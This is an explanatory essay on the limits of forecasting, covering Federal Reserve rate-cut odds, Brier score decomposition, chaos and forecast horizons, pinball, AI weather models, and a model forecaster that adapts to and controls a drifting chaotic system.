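# Does greater intelligence improve the prediction of social and economic systems?

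## What a forecast is, how it is scored, and why it fails

A forecast is a statement, made in advance, of how likely an event is or how large a quantity will be. Economists forecast inflation, pollsters forecast elections and intelligence analysts forecast wars. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and was uncertain of nothing. Nobody expects to build such an intellect, but people now ask AI systems as well as experts about the future, and these systems may one day reason far better than any person. How much better they would then predict a market or a war depends on why such forecasts go wrong today and on what happens when the other people and machines involved also become more capable.

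Whether a central bank will cut its interest rate next month is a simple question to forecast. In November 2025 traders were asking it about the US Federal Reserve (the Fed), whose rate-setting committee would decide on 10 December. In mid-October, futures prices had implied a chance of more than 95%, which then fell below 50%, according to Morningstar's *A December US Fed Interest Rate Cut Looks Likely*. On 19 November the government cancelled the October employment report and traders dropped nearly all their bets on a cut, as Bloomberg's *Bond Market Wagers on Fed Rate Cut Crumble on Jobs Data Void* (2025) reported. Fortune (2025) put the implied chance that day at 30%. Two days later John Williams, president of the New York Fed, said in a speech that he saw room for a cut in the near term, and by the following Monday the implied chance was 75.5%. The committee cut the rate on 10 December.

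### Four causes of error

The outcome alone does not show that 30% was a bad forecast. Some of what would decide the vote had not yet happened on 19 November. Chance in the system is the first cause of error. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, found this kind of error in predictions about children's lives. They interviewed 40 families from a long-running US study, after hundreds of researchers had tried to predict the children's school grades at 15 from data gathered up to age nine. A boy they call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. In that one term he was attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games, which no questionnaire at age nine could have recorded.

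Forecasts can also suffer from missing data, when a fact exists but the forecaster doesn't have it. A government shutdown disrupted official statistics in autumn 2025, so nobody had the usual jobs and price figures for October. One observer quoted by S&P Global (2025) thought the lack of data made it easier for people to fill the gaps with views they already held.

A forecaster with all the facts may still have a wrong model of how they lead to the outcome. S&P Global also cited an analyst named Simons, who studied recent comments by committee members and expected them to vote 7 to 5 for a rate cut. They did vote for a cut, but by 9 to 3, and one of the three dissenters wanted a larger one (Federal Reserve, 2025). Simons may have misread the members, or some of them may have decided late, and a single miss is rarely enough to tell which.

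The last cause of failure is too little computation. Twelve voters can vote yes or no in 4,096 combinations, and each voter may respond to the data and to the other eleven. Someone with the right facts and the right model might still not have time to work out the forecast.

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, separate three of these causes mathematically for the case of a program that learns from examples. They start from the best predictor possible given the inputs. Even that one makes errors, which correspond to chance. Whatever a real program loses beyond this they split into a sum:

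excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises when the family of models being considered does not contain the best predictor. Estimation error comes from having too few examples to pick the best member of the family, and optimisation error from stopping the search before finding the member that fits the examples best. A richer family lowers the approximation error, but choosing among its members takes more examples. The Fed normally meets eight times a year, so forty years yield about 320 scheduled decisions, many of them under other chairs and in other conditions. A very flexible model of the committee would need more examples than that.

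Greater intelligence can directly improve the model and the computation, because a more capable forecaster can think of better explanations and work out more of their consequences. It helps only partly with missing data. A more capable forecaster can learn more from the data that exist, for example by using private payroll surveys in place of the official report, and can work out which missing fact matters most, but cannot supply data that nobody collected. Greater intelligence cannot reduce the error that comes from chance.

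*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example that shows why more data helps only partly. A hidden coin toss determines the answer to a question. The forecaster can collect as much data as she likes, but only from a place where the toss doesn't affect what she observes. Even a million observations there teach her nothing about the answer, although one from the right place would settle it. A forecaster of the Fed who reads ten thousand more newspaper columns could be in the same position if they all repeat information already reflected in market prices.

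The Fed presents a further difficulty that coins do not, because officials, traders and employers are all agents, meaning that each observes, chooses and adapts. A trading program is an agent too. Together they form a complex adaptive system, in which many interacting agents change their behaviour in response to events and to one another. Williams's speech, for example, changed the traders' bets within hours. A model that fitted such a system last year can be wrong this year because the agents have since learned something.

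### Where the irreducible part begins

Reducible uncertainty is the part of forecast error that better data, models or reasoning would remove. Irreducible uncertainty is the part that no forecaster could remove with the information obtainable at the time. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the Swahili word "kichwa". A person who speaks no Swahili is as unsure whether the word means head or tail as she is about how the coin will land, but she could look up the word in a dictionary.

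Because the definition includes only information "obtainable at the time", it does not depend on whether Laplace was right about the universe. Even if every particle has a definite position, a forecaster who cannot find out those positions cannot use them. The definition also makes the line between chance and knowledge depend on what information is allowed. Suppose that the best possible forecast of a rate cut from public information is 70%. A second forecaster also hears what one wavering committee member says in private, which moves her forecast to 90% six times in ten and to 40% the other four. Her forecasts still average 70%, so they do not contradict the public one, but the private information lets her predict a good part of what the first forecaster had to treat as chance.

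Lundberg and colleagues make the same point by considering what would change each kind of error. More past cases or a better way of learning reduces only learning error, the reducible part. Irreducible error changes only when someone changes the facts recorded about each case or the question itself. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, conclude that nobody can call an outcome unpredictable without naming the information set, and that nobody can know how close current methods are to the ceiling. The logic is hard to fault, but when large additions of data and better methods stop improving the forecasts, chance becomes the more likely explanation for the remaining error.

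Predictability also depends on how far ahead a forecast looks. *Limbo for Longer* (The Daily Upside, 2026) reported that in late January 2026 futures prices implied a 97% chance that the Fed would leave its rate unchanged that week, an 84% chance that it would do so in March and a 70% chance in April. Bank of America expected cuts in June and July, and Goldman Sachs expected them in June and September. On 16 September the Fed raised its rate to a range of 3.75% to 4%, according to *Fed January Hike Odds Jump to 63.5%* (The Rio Times, 2026). The forecast horizon is how far ahead a forecast still beats a simple baseline, such as the historical frequency of the event. Two banks' missed forecasts are too little evidence to establish that horizon for interest rates, which would take many forecasts at each distance and a way of scoring them.

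### Scoring a probability

Scoring a forecast requires an outcome that nobody can dispute, and small differences in a question's wording can change how it is settled. In December 2026 the betting site Polymarket offered a contract on the size of the Fed's interest rate change at its January meeting, while Kalshi offered one on whether the rate would be above 4.25% after that meeting. The Rio Times found almost the same price on both, about 63%. But if the Fed had raised the rate by half a point in December and left it unchanged in January, Kalshi's contract would have paid out, while Polymarket's would have been settled as "no change".

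The most common score for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome across all questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0. A forecaster who says 50% on every question scores 0.25, whatever the outcomes.

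Now let the true chance of a rate cut be q, meaning the best probability that the allowed information supports, and let a forecaster state p. With chance q the event happens and she scores (1 − p)²; otherwise she scores p². *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra that turns the average of the two into something more useful:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

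No forecaster can reduce the term q(1 − q), because it does not contain p. The other term is the squared gap between the stated probability, p, and the true one, q. If q is 0.7, the best possible forecaster states 0.7 and expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A forecaster who states 0.6 expects 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22. An error of ten percentage points, which could matter a great deal to a bank, raises the expected score by only 0.01, or less than 5%.

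Because the score squares the gap, halving a forecaster's error in probability removes three quarters of the avoidable loss. Further improvement soon becomes hard to see, and it is also hard to distinguish from luck. On three questions in ten of this kind, the event fails to happen and the rival at 0.6 gets the better score. The expected difference between the two forecasters' scores would reach twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions of this kind. One great merit of the score is that a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating what she believes, because shading the number in either direction adds to the squared gap.

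The second forecaster's private source lowers the floor on her expected score from 0.21 to 0.15. Her expected score is 0.09 in the six cases out of ten where she forecasts 90%, and 0.24 in the four where she forecasts 40%, which averages to 0.15. No amount of reasoning from public facts alone could have lowered the floor below 0.21.

### Calibration, discrimination and baselines

Nobody knows q for a real committee, so in practice we test a forecaster on many questions together. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the events to which she gave an 80% probability happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. In 1973 Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score equals miscalibration, minus a term for discrimination called resolution, plus the uncertainty of the questions themselves. To see how these parts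 behave, suppose three forecasters face the same questions, half of which turn out yes. The second and third sort the questions into the same two piles, and the event happens for 80% of the questions in one pile and 20% in the other.

| Probabilities stated | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 80% on one pile, 20% on the other | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
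| 95% on one pile, 5% on the other | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1825 | 0.27 |

A forecaster who always says 50% can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. Suppose two other forecasters sort questions into the same likely and unlikely groups, but one says 95% and 5% where the other correctly says 80% and 20%. The first scores worse only because she is overconfident, which she could correct without learning anything new about the world. Resolution is much harder to improve, because it requires telling apart cases that looked alike. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier model of how widely Twitter posts would spread. Its predictions matched reality almost perfectly on average, but it explained only about a third of the variation between individual posts.

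The skill score in the last column is how far the forecaster's Brier score falls below the baseline's, as a fraction of the baseline's. The baseline here always forecasts the overall frequency of the event, and a forecast that cannot beat it is useless, however low its raw score. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) states that a forecast beats this baseline exactly when its resolution exceeds its miscalibration. Raw scores from different sets of questions are not comparable because some questions are much easier than others. For example, anyone can get an excellent Brier score by forecasting that the United States will not bomb Canada next month.

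The choice of baseline can also make the same gain look trivial or large. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study co-written by Daniel Reeves. In that study, prediction markets (where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability) beat a simple statistical model of sports results by only 3%, or 0.4 percentage points on the study's error measure. But adding the two teams' past results to a model that used only home advantage had gained just 0.8 points. The market's extra gain was half as large as the gain from knowing how good the teams were, so the 3% figure makes it look smaller than it was.

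According to the same essay, the best human forecasts beat the Brier score for answering 50% to everything by 0.04 on the sports questions and by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. If the forecasts were well calibrated, their typical distance from 50% was the square root of that gap, or about 20 percentage points for sports and 36 for geopolitics. Sports leagues work to keep matches even, which makes results harder to predict, so the larger gap for geopolitics reflects easier questions at least as much as better forecasters.

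### What "more intelligent" can mean

People who claim that a more intelligent forecaster would predict better often don't say what the extra intelligence consists of. It may be more computation, which lets the forecaster consider more of the possible combinations of twelve votes. It may be the ability to read more data, since a program can go through every speech the committee members have ever given, which no analyst does. It may be better models, such as a more accurate account of how officials trade off jobs against inflation. Or it may be better judgement, which includes weighing conflicting evidence and knowing how far to move from the baseline.

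A forecaster can be strong in one of reading, computation and judgement without being strong in the others. Superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, read far less than a machine can. AI forecasters are language models that give probabilities for future events, usually by using search tools and combining several runs. They can read and compute a great deal, but their judgement has to be tested separately. In chaotic systems, where small errors grow quickly, even a great deal of extra computation may extend forecasts only slightly further ahead.

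The formula for the expected score separates the two questions that matter for any more capable forecaster, human or machine. The first is how much such a forecaster could improve on today's best, either by shrinking the squared gap (p − q)² they still leave or by finding new information that makes some of what now counts as chance predictable. The second is how forecasters change q itself. The formula treats the true chance q as fixed, but in a market or a war the forecasters are often agents in the system. When more capable agents join and act on their forecasts, the true chances may move closer to certainty or further from it, and they may become easier or harder for everyone else to estimate.

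## How noise, error growth and computing cost limit a forecast

The further ahead we forecast, the closer the best available probability usually comes to the historical frequency. In some systems this happens because new outside events keep affecting them. In others it would happen even without them, because errors too small to notice today grow until they ruin the forecast. Physicists call such systems chaotic, and for simple ones they can calculate how soon a forecast becomes useless.

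### The horizon law

Suppose that a forecaster has an exact model of a chaotic system but measures its present state with a small error, d. The error grows exponentially on average, so after time t it is

d·exp(λt)

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which a small error grows. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches D, the largest that the forecaster can tolerate. Setting d·exp(λT) equal to D and solving for T gives the forecast horizon:

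T = (1/λ)·ln(D/d)

Because d is inside a logarithm, every tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by the same amount of time, ln(10)/λ. If errors double every day, this is 3.3 days. To see twice as far ahead, a forecaster whose error is a hundredth of the tolerable size must reduce it to a ten-thousandth of that size. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use these logarithmic returns to respond to Laplace. Exact knowledge of the present might allow exact prediction, but approximate knowledge of a chaotic system's present does not allow even approximate prediction of its distant future.

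### Twelve bounces of a pinball

The research group AI Impacts analyzes a simplified game of pinball. Three disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle, with gaps of L = 5 cm between them, and a ball bounces from one to another without friction. Two balls that approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart meet its curved surface at slightly different angles. The difference is at least d/R, and the reflection doubles it. By the time the balls reach the next disk, they are at least 2L·d/R apart. With these dimensions 2L/R is 5, so each bounce multiplies an error in the ball's position by at least five.

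An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres across. Over 12 bounces, an error of that size grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, and reaches 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the centre could miss. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 4.3 bounces (ln 1000 / ln 5).

AI Impacts overstates Heisenberg's uncertainty principle when it concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces. It says the principle prevents anyone from locating the ball more precisely than the width of an atom, but for an 80-gram steel ball moving at about a metre per second, the principle would allow an error as small as roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. Correcting this adds only about ten bounces, and heat and rough surfaces would spoil the forecast much earlier.

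Noise during the game has the same effect as a bad measurement at the start. If the table shakes and adds a new error of size s at each bounce, the total error after n bounces is s(5ⁿ − 1)/4. An initial error of s/4 would grow to almost the same size, so a perfect measurement at launch would not help much.

Some people are still far better at pinball than others, partly because they choose shots whose outcome they can predict. According to AI Impacts, professionals catch the ball on the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it to them, which keeps it out of the part of the board where its motion is chaotic.

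### Where extra skill makes the most difference

Two hypothetical forecasters share an exact model of the pinball but use different cameras. One camera measures the ball's position to within 0.1 mm and the other to within 0.0001 mm, a thousand times more precisely. The table shows their errors after two, six and ten bounces, with "lost" for any error larger than a disk.

| Bounces ahead | Ordinary camera | Better camera |
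|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 mm | 0.0025 mm |
| 6 | lost | 1.6 mm |
| 10 | lost | lost |

Both forecasters can usually predict which disk the ball will hit two bounces ahead, so the better camera hardly improves the score. Ten bounces ahead, both can rely only on how often the ball hits each disk. The better camera gives a useful advantage only from about four to seven bounces ahead. According to AI Impacts, a superintelligence might out-predict people after eight bounces by designing sharper cameras, but it too would soon reach a limit.

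A more capable forecaster's advantage over a less capable one should therefore be small at short range, largest at intermediate range and small again at very long range. The ability needed to make the best possible forecast may still keep rising as forecasts reach further ahead, because the remaining patterns become harder to find, even though finding them improves the forecast less.

The claim also depends on two conditions. First, short-range forecasts must be easy. This is true of pinballs but not of lottery draws, where the cleverer forecaster has no advantage at any distance. Second, both forecasters must know the historical frequencies equally well when forecasting at long range. Someone who has worked out that the ball hits one disk 40% of the time will keep a small advantage at any distance over someone who assumes it hits that disk a third of the time.

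### Weather and the two-week limit

Weather services check their daily global forecasts against what happened, so they know better than forecasters in most other fields how far ahead their forecasts are useful. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues put that range at about 10 days for the best physics-based model in 2019, up from 7 days thirty years earlier. By convention, a forecast counts as useful while the departures from normal it predicts, usually in air pressure patterns about five kilometres up, correlate at 0.6 or more with the observed departures.

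The horizon law on its own sets no final limit, because a forecaster could in principle keep shrinking d. In 1969 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere does have a limit. Atmospheric motions range from gusts to storms thousands of kilometres wide, and errors grow faster in the smaller ones. A forecaster who learns about motions half as large as before gains only the time that errors take to spread from that size to the next one up. In the kind of turbulence that has such a limit, each halving gains about 0.63 times as much time as the one before, so even endless halvings would gain no more than about 2.7 times as much as the first. Zhang and colleagues explain that the argument depends on how much energy the small motions contain. If they contained much less, the gains would not shrink and there would be no limit.

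Later simulations showed how small errors grow physically. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, by Selz and Craig, describes how tiny errors grow in storm clouds until, within 6 to 12 hours, two simulations that began almost identically have their clouds in unrelated places. Waves in the air then spread the differences, and large weather systems amplify them until even the planet-wide patterns no longer match after about two weeks. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's argument and goes back to a 1966 report led by Jule Charney, in which errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

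Zhang and colleagues tested the limit by running modern models several times from almost the same starting state. In one case, a 15-day forecast missed a cold surge over northern Europe in January 2016. When they changed the starting state by a tenth of today's measurement uncertainty, the new forecast differed from the first about as much as the first had differed from the real weather. Overall, they estimated that measuring the starting state ten times better would extend the horizon by up to five days. By the horizon law, a five-day gain implies that errors double about every day and a half.

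If λ stayed constant, a further tenfold improvement would add five more days. Lorenz's argument implies that it would add much less, because the fast error growth in the clouds would take over. Selz and Craig report an estimate that this happens once the starting errors fall to about a tenth of their present size. Better measurement can therefore still improve weather forecasts substantially, but the gains should become small beyond that point.

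### What AI weather models found

AI weather models are neural networks that learn how one state of the atmosphere follows another from about forty years of reconstructed global weather. Most contain no physics equations. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, note that such models have outperformed the leading physics-based models in forecasts up to 10 days ahead and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

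One experiment seemed to exceed the two-week limit. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used Google DeepMind's model GraphCast to calculate how each small change to the starting state would alter the forecast. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting state until the forecast followed the actual weather. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in weather analysis, yet they cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 longer runs, forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and detectably better than the unadjusted ones for 33 days.

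Nobody can forecast with this method, because it requires knowing the later weather. It was meant to show that a model can follow the real atmosphere for about four weeks from some starting states. Vonich and Hakim took this to suggest that errors in small motions may affect the large patterns only weakly. But tuning millions of numbers in hindsight can also compensate for faults in the model. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting states to Huawei's model Pangu-Weather, the error four days ahead fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

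A follow-up experiment by Vonich and Hakim makes it much harder to argue that their 30-day result reveals a longer natural limit. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting state alone and made small corrections to GraphCast itself, again in hindsight. This cut the ten-day error by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state. A separate correction for each forecast day cut the error by 87%. Because changing either the starting state or the model works almost equally well, a good fit cannot show which of them was wrong. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure of their original interpretation.

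They also tried accepting a change to the start only if it improved Pangu-Weather's forecast too. The benefit of the adjusted starts then fell from 79% to 31% in GraphCast and rose from 14% to 21% in Pangu-Weather. Some of the improvement probably reflects better knowledge of the atmosphere. But agreement between these two models is weaker evidence of that than it looks. *The physics of AI weather models* (Craig, Selz and colleagues, 2026) found that different AI weather models represent the atmosphere in similar ways, so they may share errors.

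Researchers also dispute whether errors grow in AI models as they do in the real atmosphere. Selz and Craig started six models from states that differed by a thousandth of normal measurement uncertainty. In some, the differences grew slowly at every scale, as if there were no final limit to how far ahead the atmosphere could be predicted. In others, they grew fast at first, but only because of numerical noise, which in some cases depended on the type of processor. Chen and colleagues tested four models that produce many possible forecasts at once and found that errors spread to larger scales, but without the rapid early growth at small ones. Their evidence for the missing growth is weaker, because they used a single starting date and three of the four models began with small-scale differences already about as large as they could get.

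Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that the missing error growth helps to explain why AI models forecast so well. The training data leave out fast, small motions, so a network learns their average effect on the large patterns without learning the error growth they cause. The researchers tested this on Lorenz's simplified atmosphere, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on widely spaced snapshots of the slow variables had a Lyapunov exponent (the rate at which small errors grow) about one-eighth of the true system's. It also forecast the slow variables much better than a network trained on the full data.

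They found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which has versions that advance the weather by different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. With one-hour steps, small errors grew in a way much closer to physics-based simulations, but useful forecasts lasted only 2.0 days. Part of this loss may occur because the one-hour version has to run 24 times as often and can add a little error each time. But in Lorenz's system, the researchers also varied which variables the network saw, and the trend was the same.

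Slow error growth in an AI model does not prove that errors grow slowly in the atmosphere. Estimates of the natural limit therefore still rely on physics-based simulations, which also have faults. The best supported estimate for day-to-day weather remains two weeks or slightly more. The finding by Hassanzadeh and colleagues still matters beyond meteorology because it shows that ignoring fine detail can produce better predictions of large patterns than trying to follow everything.

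### Patterns that cost too much to extract

Intelligence can also bring low returns in systems that are not chaotic, when a pattern exists but takes more data or computation to extract than it is worth. Computational mechanics, a branch of complexity theory, offers two quantities for describing this. Both are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The reducible information, E, is how much less uncertain the future becomes once the forecaster knows the past:

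E = H(future) − H(future given the past)

where H stands for uncertainty in bits. The forecasting complexity, C, is how much a forecaster has to remember about the past to predict as well as possible. To calculate it, one groups together all the pasts that lead to the same forecast and asks how uncertain it is, in bits, which group the actual past will fall into. E can never be larger than C.

For a light that alternates between red and green, E and C are both one bit, because remembering the present colour is enough to predict the next. At the other extreme, suppose someone tosses a fair coin 100 times, then tosses once a second coin whose chance of heads equals the share of heads in those 100 tosses. To predict the last toss, a forecaster needs the number of heads, which takes about 4.4 bits to record (C). But that number is usually close to 50, so knowing it removes only about 0.007 bits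 of uncertainty about the last toss (E), and E/C is below 0.2%. Counting the first 100 tosses improves the expected Brier score only from 0.25 to 0.2475.

Where E/C is low, a forecaster who can remember and analyse far more than others will predict only slightly better. Political forecasts many years ahead may be like this, since they could require deep knowledge of many countries and still be little more accurate than the historical frequency, but nobody has measured E or C for them. Skill can still be useful when the ratio is low. A bank that places thousands of similar bets can profit from a tiny advantage, and knowledge acquired for one question may help with the next.

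The ratio leaves out computing time, which can matter even more. A good cipher uses a short key to produce a long stream of digits. Anyone who remembers the key can predict every digit, but someone who sees only the digits would need an impossible amount of computation to find the key. Weather forecasting is a less extreme case, though it has also come to need more computation. Heninger and Johnson note that its range has grown steadily over the decades, and they guess that this is because exponentially more computing power has been applied to a problem that gets exponentially harder.

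Some systems may be computationally irreducible, the physicist Stephen Wolfram's term for systems whose behaviour can't be worked out faster than by calculating every step. His best-known example is a row of black and white cells, in which each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Nobody has found a much quicker way to get the colour of the middle cell after a million steps than to calculate all million. A faster computer still helps, because it can run ahead of the system. No one has proved that markets or elections are irreducible, or that their irreducible details would matter to a forecaster who only wants to predict a broad outcome, such as who wins an election.

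### Are societies chaotic?

A system is chaotic if it follows fixed rules, stays within bounds and has a positive Lyapunov exponent. Measuring the exponent requires following two nearly identical states to see how fast they separate. Meteorologists can do this in simulations that they have tested against thousands of forecasts. Economists have no comparable simulation. They can observe only one run of an economy, and its rules change as people learn. When economists searched stock prices and output figures for chaos in the 1980s and 1990s, they found nonlinear patterns but no convincing evidence of chaos. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but they leave open how much this affects what people do.

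Societies can be sensitive to small causes without being chaotic. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the US presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. Rain in a few towns might have changed the result. The same rain would not have changed an election with a margin of ten percentage points, whereas a chaotic system amplifies small errors from almost any starting point. The horizon law is therefore a reason to expect limits on social forecasts, but no one can calculate those limits in months by putting a social Lyapunov exponent into it.

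Averages and slow variables often stay predictable long after individual paths become unpredictable. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI weather models for two simulated years, far beyond the point where they could match the actual weather. Some broke down, one within about eight days. But two, Aurora and SFNO, kept producing largely realistic weather with the right seasons. Aurora did so even when the researchers started it from a picture of a cat. When they gave it January weather labelled as June, it moved to June conditions within days. The simulated season depends on the date given to the model and hardly at all on the starting weather.

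Populations have slow variables too. The people who will be 60 in twenty years are already 40, so demographers can estimate their number well without knowing what will happen to any one of them. Averages over many people are also predictable if the people act independently. If a million voters each have an even chance of choosing either of two parties, a forecast of one party's share will typically be off by only 0.05 percentage points.

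That calculation fails when people influence each other or react to the same news. If the choices of any two voters have a correlation of just 0.01, the typical error rises to about 5 percentage points, and adding more voters does not reduce it. An average over a whole country can then be almost as hard to predict as an average over a hundred independent people.

Long-run statistics can also fail. Heninger and Johnson point out that some chaotic systems are non-stationary, meaning the frequencies of outcomes change unpredictably, and that others are multistable, meaning they settle into different patterns of behaviour depending on how they start. In a society, a war or a new technology can change these frequencies, and a forecaster who relies on the old ones may not notice until several forecasts have gone wrong.

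## A model forecaster in a changing chaotic system, alone and with a rival

When the rules of a system change, old observations can mislead a forecaster, but discarding them leaves less to learn from. The physicists Alfred Hübler and David Pines, in *Prediction and Adaptation in an Evolving Chaotic Environment* (1993), calculated the best compromise for a simple chaotic system. They then added a second forecaster and let both push the system, so that each could disturb what the other was trying to predict.

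### The system and the forecaster

The system has a single variable, y, which lies between 0 and 1 and changes in steps:

y(n+1) = p·y(n)·(1 − y(n)) + noise

Here p is a setting of the system, not a probability. When p is between 1 and 3, y settles at one value. Between 3 and about 3.45, y alternates between two values, and as p rises further it cycles through four, then eight, and so on. Above about 3.57, y is mostly chaotic, although it repeats in some narrow ranges of p called periodic windows. The noise has a typical size σ, which was 0.006 in most runs. At each step, p also drifts by a small random amount of typical size s.

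The forecaster is a program that records y and estimates the rule that generates it. It joins the observed points with straight lines and fits the result with a Fourier series, which is a sum of waves of increasing frequency. Its memory, N, is the number of recent observations it uses, and its complexity, K, is the number of parameters in its model, roughly one for each wave. The true rule is a parabola with one parameter. Hübler and Pines gave the program waves instead to show that it could predict well without exactly the right kind of model.

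Error is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, divided by σ². Even a program that knew the rule and the current p exactly couldn't predict the noise, and this irreducible uncertainty keeps the error from falling below 1 on average.

To look further ahead, the program feeds each forecast back into its model. Its squared error then grows by a factor of exp(2λ) with each extra step, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. At p = 4, λ is ln 2, so a typical error doubles and its square grows fourfold. Always forecasting 0.5, the long-run average of y at this setting, gives a squared error of about 3,500 on the same scale. A program with a perfect 1 at one step ahead reaches 1,024 at six steps and 4,096 at seven, so its forecast horizon is six steps.

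The true horizon is probably shorter. The fourfold rule describes typical growth, but an average of squared errors gives extra weight to the values of y where errors grow fastest. At p = 4 that average can grow eightfold per step, which would reduce the horizon to four steps.

### Why a forecaster can remember too much

For a forecast one step ahead, Hübler and Pines estimate the error as

error = 1 + K/N + A/(2σ²) + B·s²·N/(6σ²)

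The 1 is the noise floor. K/N is the error from estimating K parameters from N noisy observations. A is the sum of the squared sizes of the waves that the model leaves out, so it shrinks as the model becomes more complex. K/N and A correspond to the estimation error and approximation error that Bottou and Bousquet separated.

The last term is the error from outdated data. A program that fits its model to the last N steps while p wanders gets a model of average conditions over those steps, which lags behind the present. The squared lag grows in proportion to N. B measures how strongly the waves in the model depend on p.

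A longer memory therefore lowers one term and raises another. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

N = (σ/s)·√(6K/B)

The best memory is longer when the system is noisier and shorter when it changes faster. The model has the best complexity when it includes only the waves that are larger than the uncertainty in their estimated size. Including any other wave adds more error than leaving it out. A short memory makes every estimate more uncertain, so fewer waves are worth including. In a run with 100 observations and no drift, the error was lowest with about 10 waves.

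Hübler and Pines assume that the size of the waves falls with the square of their frequency. The best K is then proportional to the fourth root of N, and combining this with the formula for N gives

best K ∝ s^(−2/7) and best N ∝ s^(−8/7)

If p drifts ten times faster and nothing else changes, the best complexity falls to 0.52 times its former value (10^(−2/7)), and the best memory falls to about one-fourteenth of its former value. The table applies this to a forecaster whose best settings under slow drift are 20 waves and 700 observations.

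| | Slow drift | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Best complexity (waves) | 20 | 10 |
| Best memory (observations) | 700 | 50 |
| Error one step ahead | 1.07 | 1.48 |
| Error if the forecaster knows the rule is a parabola | 1.01 | 1.13 |

The last row gives a rough idea of what greater intelligence could add. A forecaster that has discovered the right kind of model only has to estimate p, and under fast drift it avoids almost three quarters of the error above the floor. But by the horizon law, reducing the initial error from 1.48 to 1.13 lets it predict only about a fifth of a step further ahead.

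Memory also determines how quickly a forecaster recovers from a shock. In one run, Hübler and Pines suddenly changed p from 4 to 3.5. A program with a memory of 100 observations saw its error jump, then return to its old level within 100 steps, once all the observations from before the change had dropped out of its memory.

Anyone who fits a model to past data while the system drifts faces the conflict between noise and outdated data, even if the system isn't chaotic and the rule is different. An economist who forecasts the Fed faces it when she decides whether to include decisions from the 1980s. The exact numbers are less general. When the drift becomes ten times faster, the best complexity falls to about a fifth, instead of a half, for a curve whose waves shrink only in proportion to their frequency. A forecaster that already has the right one-parameter model has nothing to simplify, but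 it still needs a shorter memory.

The program gives every observation within its memory equal weight. This is crude, but when the drift is slow and random, the best possible weighting, which favours recent observations, would reduce the combined error from noise and outdated data by only about 13%.

### Prediction through control

The program can also make the system easier to predict by pushing it. It chooses a path for y to follow, which Hübler and Pines call the goal dynamics, and generates this path from the same rule with a value of p that it picks itself. At each step it applies

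push = next value on the path − model's forecast from the present value on the path

If the model is accurate and y is already close to the path, y will also be close to the path at the next step. In one run the system was fully chaotic, with p = 4. At step 1,100 the program switched on its control with a goal of p = 2.6, a setting at which y settles at 0.615. The prediction error fell sharply soon afterwards.

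Near 0.615, a small deviation from the path shrinks by about 8% per step, whereas in the free system it would double on average. With an accurate model, the error then levels off at about 7 however far ahead the program forecasts. Control can therefore remove the limit that chaos sets on the forecast horizon, which a better model could not do. But this works only where deviations shrink, so at p = 4 a constant goal has to lie between 0.375 and 0.625.

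Control also takes a lot of force. Left alone, the system would move from 0.615 to about 0.947, so the program has to push it back by 0.33 at every step. That is a third of the variable's range and 55 times the typical noise. The model leaves out the cost of control, which Hübler and Pines acknowledge an economic version would have to include. They suggest that stock traders do something similar when they place early trades to probe how the market will behave that day. Few traders could afford to hold a price in place, though. A central bank can hold a short-term interest rate near its target, and can predict that rate well because it controls it.

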